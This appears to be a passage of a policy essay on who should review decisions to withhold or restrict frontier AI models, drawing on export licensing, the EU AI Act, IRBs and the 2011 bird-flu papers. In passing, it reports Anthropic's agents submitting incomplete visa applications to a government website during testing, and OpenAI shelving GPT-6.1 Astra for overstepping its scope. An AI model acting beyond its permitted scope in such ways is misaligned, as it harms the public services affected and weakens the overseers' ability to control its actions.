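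Officials presented the final version to selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants in the process would get the details. Participants could not scan or photograph the document, so they were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

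People at the meetings revealed some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, though it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, but Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering whether to include them. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because no check after release can prevent such a model from spreading.

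The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Semafor also reported worries in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew too little about.

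Some of this secrecy is hard to justify. De Mooy accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. A cyber capability is harder to express as a number than key length, but officials could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, the number of models reviewed, and the outcomes without helping an attacker.

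De Mooy also considered the 30-day limit poorly defined. Developers do not know when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends. She found the same gaps in the handling of GPT-5.6.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even confirm that it took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". The public therefore knows the government had an opportunity to examine Astra, but not what the government's testers found or whether they influenced the limits on the model's cyber features.

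The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June.

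Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The Force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

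The Force does not review access decisions. Its charter reportedly covers the risks of AI, how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. Clayton wants developers to report incidents promptly and may recommend making this mandatory. He cited the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) also quotes him as insisting that the government was not "holding people back" from developing AI. Mandatory reporting would give a future reviewer better evidence about dangerous models, but it would do little for a researcher whom a developer had refused access.

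The administration also drew CAISI closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

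### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers that CAISI and the British institute lack. The Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", and it presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can measure this figure and predict it before training begins. But, as De Mooy warns, additional training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without taking it over such a threshold. The figure is useful for choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

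Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, using its own AI Office or independent experts it appoints. The Commission can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

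Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request, or refuses access for an evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The Commission could have settled some of the factual questions in the Fable dispute, because it would not have needed Anthropic's permission to test the safeguards. It could also have supported an order to restrict the model with its own experts' findings. But Articles 92 and 93 do not let it force a developer to supply a withheld model. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain that its developer has broken the Act, but declining to offer a model in Europe does not by itself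 break the Act. A European bank shut out of Project Glasswing would have no remedy under the Act.

When the Commission restricts a model, it is itself making an access decision. It has to give reasons, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This is better than an unpublished framework, but the courts, not the Commission, provide the independent review.

### Would an institute be a credible reviewer?

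The best argument for an institute is its expertise. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its staff had the skills to check both sides' claims about the Fable jailbreak. Government testers can also hold security clearances, so an agency can show them evidence that it would not show a university or a newspaper. OpenAI has pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

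Government AI institutes' testing methods are less settled than those in older fields. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. No standard process yet exists for testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, says that a tester who checks only whether an agent's flight booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A reviewer of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its scope would therefore have to examine everything the model did, which would require OpenAI's records.

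An institute that relies on consent may never get those records. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models after OpenAI, Google and others had begun to do so. A developer can also keep an internal model out of the process. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry even when it gets access, and notes that it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. This role is compatible with rigorous testing, but staff who need a developer's next model have a reason not to rule publicly that the developer withheld the last one without justification.

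Dependence on political leaders is a more serious problem in the United States, because the government there has restricted models itself. Within a year the White House removed CAISI's director and, according to press reports, stopped its publications and sought closer supervision of its staff. This is a problem even if CAISI's scientists report their results honestly. If they had concluded in June that the order against Anthropic was unnecessary, they would have had to tell the Commerce Secretary who signed it, and they could not have told the public. The British institute can still speak publicly, but ministers could stop it in the same way.

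An institute's remit can also be too narrow for the decision. The order's benchmark covers cyber capabilities, and CAISI's tests extend mainly to other security risks. Those tests help show whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, but not whether the right people are exempt from the restriction. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and found no published criteria for choosing them. She calls this an industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and small companies have no standing to negotiate a place. Judging such a list requires knowledge of markets and competition. The Federal Trade Commission has that knowledge, and its chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, but he has no announced role in deciding who gets a model.

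Finally, the government wants to use the models it tests. In the June order, Trump also told Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the real use of the pre-release period is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities.

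A head start can serve the public, since agencies could use it to repair hospitals' and banks' systems before criminals get a similar model. It also gives the NSA a stake in when the model is released. The agency spies on foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is more useful to it while few other people can find and fix them. If its director advised keeping a model from the public for longer, outsiders could not tell whether the aim was to protect the public or to preserve the agency's advantage.

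Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants to move oversight out of the security agencies. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The move would remove the NSA's conflict of interest, but civilian control is not enough to make a reviewer independent, since the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, is itself a civilian agency.

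## Review on the model of export licensing

The US government already has a procedure in which several departments argue under deadlines over who may receive a dangerous technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It handles tens of thousands of applications a year, so it has far more practice than any body proposed for AI. In June 2026, Commerce used the same body of law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but it did so in a letter that bypassed most of the procedure.

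### The path of an ordinary application

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license. The steps are in *Part 750* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations. They follow President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

BIS has nine days after registering an application to ask for missing information, approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer the case to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. If it fails to do this in time, the rules treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides.

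When the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce civil servant, normally decides alone after considering the departments' recommendations and anything the applicant presents in person. A department that objects to the result can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president, but the applicant cannot use this process.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
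|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State advise | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
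| President | President | 5 days to appeal | 90 |

The periods add up to 90 days, BIS's limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. But time does not count toward the limit while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, checks a foreign buyer, seeks assurances from a foreign government or notifies Congress, so a case can lawfully take longer.

Few cases reach the higher levels of review. In *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, published by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, Mi-Yong Kim estimated that about 1% of applications reached the Operating Committee, which she chaired from 2015 to 2021, and that 5% to 10% of its decisions went on to the next committee.

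If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must tell the applicant within five days of deciding. The notice must state the legal basis, the specific considerations behind the refusal (as far as national security allows), any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal once the denial becomes final.

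Under BIS's *Part 756*, the under secretary who runs the bureau decides appeals, so they stay within the Commerce Department. He can refuse a hearing, and his decision is final. He must give written reasons "within a reasonable time", a surprisingly loose limit given that the preceding procedure sets deadlines in days. The original decision stays in force unless he agrees to suspend it.

### How well the deadlines hold

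Marine Link reported that in fiscal 2023 BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in an average of 38 days each and denied 2% of them. It approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS can also return an application without a decision, which presumably happened to most of the rest. Companies with hopeless cases may never apply, and BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so the low denial rate doesn't show that BIS approves nearly anything.

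BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists about 30,500 license applications in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023, with an average processing time of 62 days. BIS notes that this is well under the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average of 60 days.

Exporters of sensitive technology report much longer reviews than the official average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, surveyed 31 of them in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the limit. The sample is small and mostly from the semiconductor industry, and companies with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Still, the survey is compatible with the official average, which can include a few hundred very slow cases among thousands of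 routine ones. Reviews of frontier models would more likely resemble the slow cases than the routine ones.

Several respondents suspected that applications for exports to China were being held at the final stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy. Some companies had hired law firms with personal connections at the bureau just to learn the status of an application. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) also contains a complaint that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, after the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff.

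The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can leave a licence application undecided after the 90-day deadline, because the applicant does not automatically receive a licence when the deadline passes. For the applicant, the delay amounts to a refusal, but without the written reasons and right of appeal that come with a formal one.

The departments that are supposed to check BIS also have trouble seeing its files. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that relevant documents were spread across classified and unclassified systems, some of which reviewers could access only on request. Officials sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute procedure, in which BIS had to share more information. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS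 acknowledged doing so in five cases and called the conditions redundant or irrelevant. Even if BIS was right about all five, it had changed joint decisions without asking the other parties.

### The "is informed" letter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, so called because the requirement begins when BIS informs the company of it. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Sending a letter is faster than making a rule, because BIS does not have to draft the rule and collect public comments while the goods are leaving the country.

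The June letter to Anthropic cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for concern about this risk, but calls it unprecedented to use the regulation against every foreign person worldwide.

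The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, Commerce may impose interim controls, including by letter, on technology that the government has identified under an earlier subsection, through a process that includes public notice and comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of the House asked Commerce whether it had gone through that process for Fable and Mythos. They also asked what evidence supported the order, whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

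If BIS had refused an ordinary application, its refusal notice would have had to address the first and last of those points. But the letter Anthropic received did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It cited the military-intelligence regulation, which indicated the kind of risk, but it did not give the facts that led Commerce to believe the risk existed. No other department had to approve the letter, so none had to record an objection or a reason for supporting it.

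In principle, Anthropic could have returned to the ordinary procedure by applying for a licence. The three departments' recommendations could then have taken until day 39, three weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic could perhaps also have appealed, since Part 756 does not list these letters among its exceptions. But the appeal would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whose superior had signed the letter.

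Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This is the best defence of acting this way. It is a sound argument for an emergency power, and a slow committee would be a poor substitute for one. But it depends on somebody settling the merits afterwards, and in June that was left to negotiations between Anthropic and the department that had issued the order.

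A letter to one company can also influence others. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's voluntary testing scheme, S&P Global reported. A developer that cooperates for this reason receives no letter and so has no decision to appeal.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

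BIS can license only exports, re-exports and transfers. Fable's weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control while customers abroad sent prompts and received answers. Whether anything was exported depends on what counts as the controlled item: the weights, the answers, or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. If the regulations controlled them, sending them abroad would plainly be an export. Showing them to a foreigner in California could also count as one, because the deemed-export rule treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's own country. The rule could therefore affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, and the company might need some of them to repair the safeguards.

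Ordinary users never see the weights, so whether giving them access counts as an export depends on what "release" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology or source code was not transferred. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. The House had meanwhile passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which there would have been little need for if BIS already had that power.

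The government would probably reply that giving access to a model is a way of releasing its technology if enough of the model's answers can transfer its abilities to another model. In this process, called distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

The regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from the object code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a release just because someone might distill the model.

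The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be cheaper than reverse engineering and a copied frontier model may be worth much more. But distillation requires many queries, so the risk of it would be a much stronger reason to limit accounts that send millions of prompts than to cut off a Canadian lawyer who sends ten.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working exploit might qualify. The user certainly receives the answer, so this argument avoids the difficulty over release. But the letter named only the two models. It did not specify any kind of output or identify the controlled items that the outputs would help someone build. Most answers would also have nothing to do with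 cyberattacks, so a ban on all access would make sense only as a precaution in case the filters failed. The dispute would then depend again on how serious the jailbreak was.

Under the existing texts, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary hosted use, but the question remains unsettled. Congress could settle it by giving BIS power over remote access, though the law would still sort people by nationality. The R Street Institute notes that the June directive did not stop an American from querying Fable and forwarding the answers abroad. If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones, an American criminal could also have kept using the model.

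### What an access panel could borrow

Published thresholds would be the most useful feature of export licensing to copy. Exporters can look up many controlled items on a list, and a company that is unsure can ask BIS to classify its product, which BIS must do within 14 days. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on AI models in an existing holding category, 0Y521, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. An AI panel that published criteria and answered such questions would let developers find out before launch whether a model was likely to raise concerns.

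A panel could also copy the mix of departments used in export licensing. Kim explains that Defense looks at what an export would add to a foreign military, Energy at nuclear uses and State at foreign relations, while Commerce can point out when a buyer could easily get a substitute elsewhere. In that case a refusal harms the American seller without keeping anything from the buyer. Anthropic made the same argument about Fable when it said other models could find the same flaws, but the letter procedure gave no department the job of testing that claim. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, already attends some of the licensing committees by invitation, without a vote. An AI panel should probably give CAISI a permanent seat and guarantee every member the same file, so that nobody has to oppose a licence to read the evidence.

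The requirement to give reasons for a refusal would carry over to AI with little change. The rule that BIS must say what changes would make it reconsider is especially valuable for AI, because a developer can retrain a safeguard in days. Anthropic eventually built a new filter, and with such a notice it would have known from the start what the filter had to achieve.

The deadlines need to change, because a 90-day procedure is too slow for a model that a competitor may match within months, and BIS's record shows that officials can ignore a deadline when missing it has no consequences for them. An emergency letter could lapse after a short period unless a majority of departments voted to confirm it. Commerce could still act quickly, but it would have to persuade other departments to keep the letter in force.

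### What does not carry over

The licensing committees ask whether a proposed export would harm national security or foreign policy, not whether withholding the item is justified. The difference matters most when a developer restricts its own model. If Anthropic leaves a European hospital out of Project Glasswing, it files no export application, so the committees have nothing to consider. Even a licence would not help the hospital, because it would allow Anthropic to supply the model but not require it to.

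The procedure also gives the main role to the wrong party for an access review. The exporter files the papers, answers questions and may appear before the Operating Committee. Its foreign customer, who may need the product more than the exporter needs the sale, has no comparable role. Appeals are a partial exception, since Part 756 opens them to "any person directly and adversely affected" by an action of BIS. A customer cut off from Fable might have qualified, but would have had to learn of a private letter and then argue against evidence that even Anthropic had not seen. An access panel could adopt the same broad wording and extend it to decisions by developers.

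Scale is another obstacle. BIS normally examines a particular item, recipient and use. A public model may have hundreds of millions of users who do new things with it every day, so a panel could not examine each one. It would have to judge the rule that admits or excludes them, such as a list of eligible sectors or a ban on certain countries. Export licensing has a small precedent for this in the provision that lets a company's technology licence also cover its regular foreign employees.

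The hardest problem is that the executive branch runs the whole system. Kim describes an arrangement meant to keep politics out of individual cases, with a neutral civil servant as chair and no single department in control. That can work when an exporter is in dispute with a regulator that has little stake in the result. It is much less reassuring when the president or a cabinet secretary wants a particular model shut down, because the Commerce Secretary chairs the highest committee and appeals go from there to the president. Officials can also bypass the committees. The White House's request over GPT-5.6 did not rest on export law, so OpenAI had no licence requirement to contest and the other departments had no application to examine.

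## Review on the model of research-ethics and biosecurity boards

Scientists have long submitted risky work to boards that include people from outside government, whereas in export licensing officials judge other officials' decisions. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) can stop a study that would endanger its participants. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on biological research that others could misuse. In 2011 NSABB recommended withholding parts of two papers on bird flu, and four months later it largely reversed itself. That case is the closest precedent for asking an outside panel whether a dangerous result should stay secret.

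### How an institutional review board decides

According to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), Congress introduced the boards in 1974 in response to the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis. Researchers left the infected men without penicillin for almost three decades after it became the standard treatment.

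The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies now share a set of regulations called the Common Rule, reproduced in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Under these rules, a review board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist, and someone with no connection to the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflict of interest may supply information but cannot take part in the review. The board may invite outside specialists, who do not vote. At a full meeting, a majority of members must be present, including a non-scientist, and a study needs the votes of most of those present.

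To approve a study, an institutional review board (IRB) must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks that researchers will choose subjects fairly, obtain their informed consent, and protect their privacy. But the IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as a risk. The bird-flu experiments used ferrets, so they did not need an IRB's approval. Even if they had used human volunteers, the IRB would have had to ignore the possibility that terrorists might copy them.

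A research-ethics board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond, though the Common Rule provides no appeal to a higher body. One experienced member can approve a low-risk study alone, but only the full board can refuse one. The board can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

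The institution's own officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve a study without the board's approval, so only the board's refusals are binding.

### How well the boards work

In 2008 and 2009, government investigators tested the ethics-review system with forged documents. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that they had invented a review board whose only physical location was a mailbox, and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" HHS registered the board through an online form, then accepted a fictitious medical-device company's assurance that it would follow the rules, although the company had named the fake board as its reviewer. A real company sent the fake board a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery.

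The investigators also sent three real commercial boards a plan to test an invented device on women recovering from surgery. One board approved it unanimously after minor edits and recorded that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device, and no member checked the FDA's public database. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board as Coast IRB, which later closed.

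The other two boards reviewed the plan properly. One asked for the results of animal tests that the investigators had mentioned but never carried out. The other requested a surgical diagram, and one of its members called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Three boards are too few to show how common bad reviews are. The investigators had also picked boards that required little paperwork, though a company looking for an easy approval would do the same.

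Commercial boards made up only 2% of boards in 2021, but GAO found that their share of reviews of experimental drug research had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48%. The pandemic may have exaggerated the increase by shutting down university research. Private equity firms had invested in commercial boards and helped consolidate them into fewer companies. Some policymakers worried that the boards might put revenue ahead of protecting research subjects.

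Commercial boards have succeeded partly because they are fast. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks to reach final approval, while two boards attached to research institutions took about 18 weeks. A slower review is not necessarily a better one, since part of the difference is that university members are often unpaid staff with other jobs. Some university boards also spend time improving a study's design.

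Nobody knows how well either kind of board protects subjects. GAO counted about 2,300 boards, yet HHS's research-protection office aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133. Inspectors checked whether boards had followed the regulations, but neither agency had measured whether the boards' reviews made subjects safer.

Adding a lay member to a review board does not guarantee a broader view. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports that nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists surveyed thought their main duty was to review the consent form. An AI panel that reserved a seat for excluded users would have to make clear that this member may question the restriction itself.

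### The bird-flu papers of 2011

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how influenza might spread among people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

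The government asked NSABB to review the papers that autumn. The board thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but feared the full methods would let others make the virus. It recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the government's resulting request to the journals unprecedented.

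The request was not binding. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Venues or Modes of Communication* (2012) recounts that the editors would consider publishing shortened papers only if flu researchers and surveillance teams who needed the full details could get them. The government began looking for a secure way to provide this access.

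Other countries also had an interest in the outcome. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012) includes a World Health Organization (WHO) statement expressing concern that the research could undermine a 2011 agreement on preparing for pandemic influenza. In January, 36 leading flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause in work on how H5N1 spreads, which they later extended. At a WHO meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results, and they later revised both papers.

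### The vote of March 2012

HHS reconvened NSABB on 29 and 30 March. The members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

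The most important clarification came from one of the researchers, who explained that the altered virus spread between ferrets in droplets but killed them only when put directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that publication would therefore not enable anyone to misuse the research soon.

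The board had also seen new field data suggesting that publishing the specific mutations could help surveillance teams recognise dangerous strains. The majority feared that censoring the papers would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was endemic.

The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about both the danger and the benefits. They thought Fouchier's altered viruses looked as harmful as the original strain, which was known to be highly dangerous to people, and that his paper would directly help someone misuse them. They also doubted that surveillance teams could use knowledge of the mutations in time to stop an outbreak. Viruses in nature might evolve differently, and watching for the laboratory mutations could distract teams from more important ones.

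More evidence had changed the board's advice without producing agreement. NSABB later wrote that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". An AI panel could split in the same way over a jailbreak, even if all its members saw the same test results. Publishing the vote and both sets of reasons, as NSABB did, at least lets outsiders see what the dispute is about.

In April 2012, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary had accepted the NSABB's advice. The Netherlands was still doing its own review of Fouchier's work, according to Collins (2012), *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*.

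NSABB was only partly independent. The health secretary appoints its voting members, and the health department had funded the experiments, convened the March meeting and set the meeting's questions. The board still advised against full publication of the research in 2011, but an outsider who opposed the redactions had no right to demand a second review. An AI panel should have members chosen by neither the developer nor the department restricting the model, and users denied access should be able to ask the panel to reopen a case.

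### The missing channel

In March 2012, NSABB asked what had become of the plan to give selected scientists the full details. The government had not yet found a workable way to do so. All the members agreed that one was badly needed, and the board urged the government to develop it quickly, though it acknowledged that many of the difficulties were legal. In its November report, the board treated designing a specific channel for sharing the details as beyond its scope.

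The 2011 compromise had depended on this channel, because the editors would not consider shortened papers without it. In its absence, NSABB's options were nearly reduced to full publication or none. The board did not give this as a reason for changing its advice, but it did stress that failing to share the information could do harm.

AI developers can already give chosen users access to a hosted model without giving anyone a copy, but they still have to decide who has a legitimate need.

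### Rules for dangerous biological research

A board that reviews only finished manuscripts discovers dangerous experiments late. The day before NSABB reversed its recommendation on the H5N1 studies, the government launched a policy requiring federal agencies to routinely review federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. NSABB welcomed the policy because officials would identify risks during the research.

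A broader US policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make pathogens more harmful or easier to spread) and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. These changes are a reason to be wary of treating US biosecurity rules as a settled model for an AI panel designed in 2026.

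Both systems also rely heavily on federal funding for their authority. The fake board in Kutz's investigation could have approved surgery at the new clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. Frontier developers raise most of their money privately, so Congress would probably have to give an AI panel its own legal authority.

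### Proposals for AI

The idea of reviewing AI research before publication gained attention after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, as IRBs do, so that researchers could avoid or monitor dangerous work. They noted that this is difficult because much AI research produces general capabilities, whose uses are hard to predict. They also warned that restricting research could concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and nations, a harm that an ordinary ethics board does not consider.

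Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences in 2019 and found that 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review. But the question described a norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, so the result does not show support for giving outsiders a veto. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and they answered long before the models of 2026 existed.

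The respondents were also fairly accepting of withholding models. Only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a high-level description of their methods. A panel that required developers to justify every withheld model would ask for more openness than most of these researchers did.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a stronger form of review in 2020. It rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers, but it could not stop the authors from publishing elsewhere or releasing a model.

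The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) proposed panels of outside experts to help set an acceptable level of risk for publication. It also wanted a record of papers refused because of their risks, including the authors' institutions. Outsiders could use this record to check whether a panel was treating a large company more leniently than a small university. The institute also suggested that reviewers imagine themselves in different social positions to help them notice who might gain or lose from the research. This would be useful, but a hospital denied access to a model would benefit more from the chance to present its own case.

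The two-committee scheme in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* brings some new members to a contested case, so it is closer to a real review of a restriction than the bird-flu case, in which NSABB reconsidered its own advice.

None of these proposals gives a full standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. A possible starting point is NSABB's November 2012 report, which lists four signs that a flu experiment may need restricted publication: the altered virus could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and someone could misuse the results with little extra information and readily available skills. A study need not show all four.

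These criteria apply fairly well to a model that finds software flaws. The panel would ask how much damage the flaws could do, how soon attackers could exploit them, whether defenders had fixed them, and how much skill an attacker would still need. NSABB noted that better countermeasures could change its judgement. Likewise, a panel might have accepted Anthropic's restriction in May, when maintainers had patched few of the flaws Mythos had found, and required a new justification once most were patched.

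### Where the analogy fails

Research-ethics boards are designed to protect people from research, not to help people whom researchers refuse to serve. A developer that had to submit its models to an ordinary IRB would need permission to release a model but not to withhold one.

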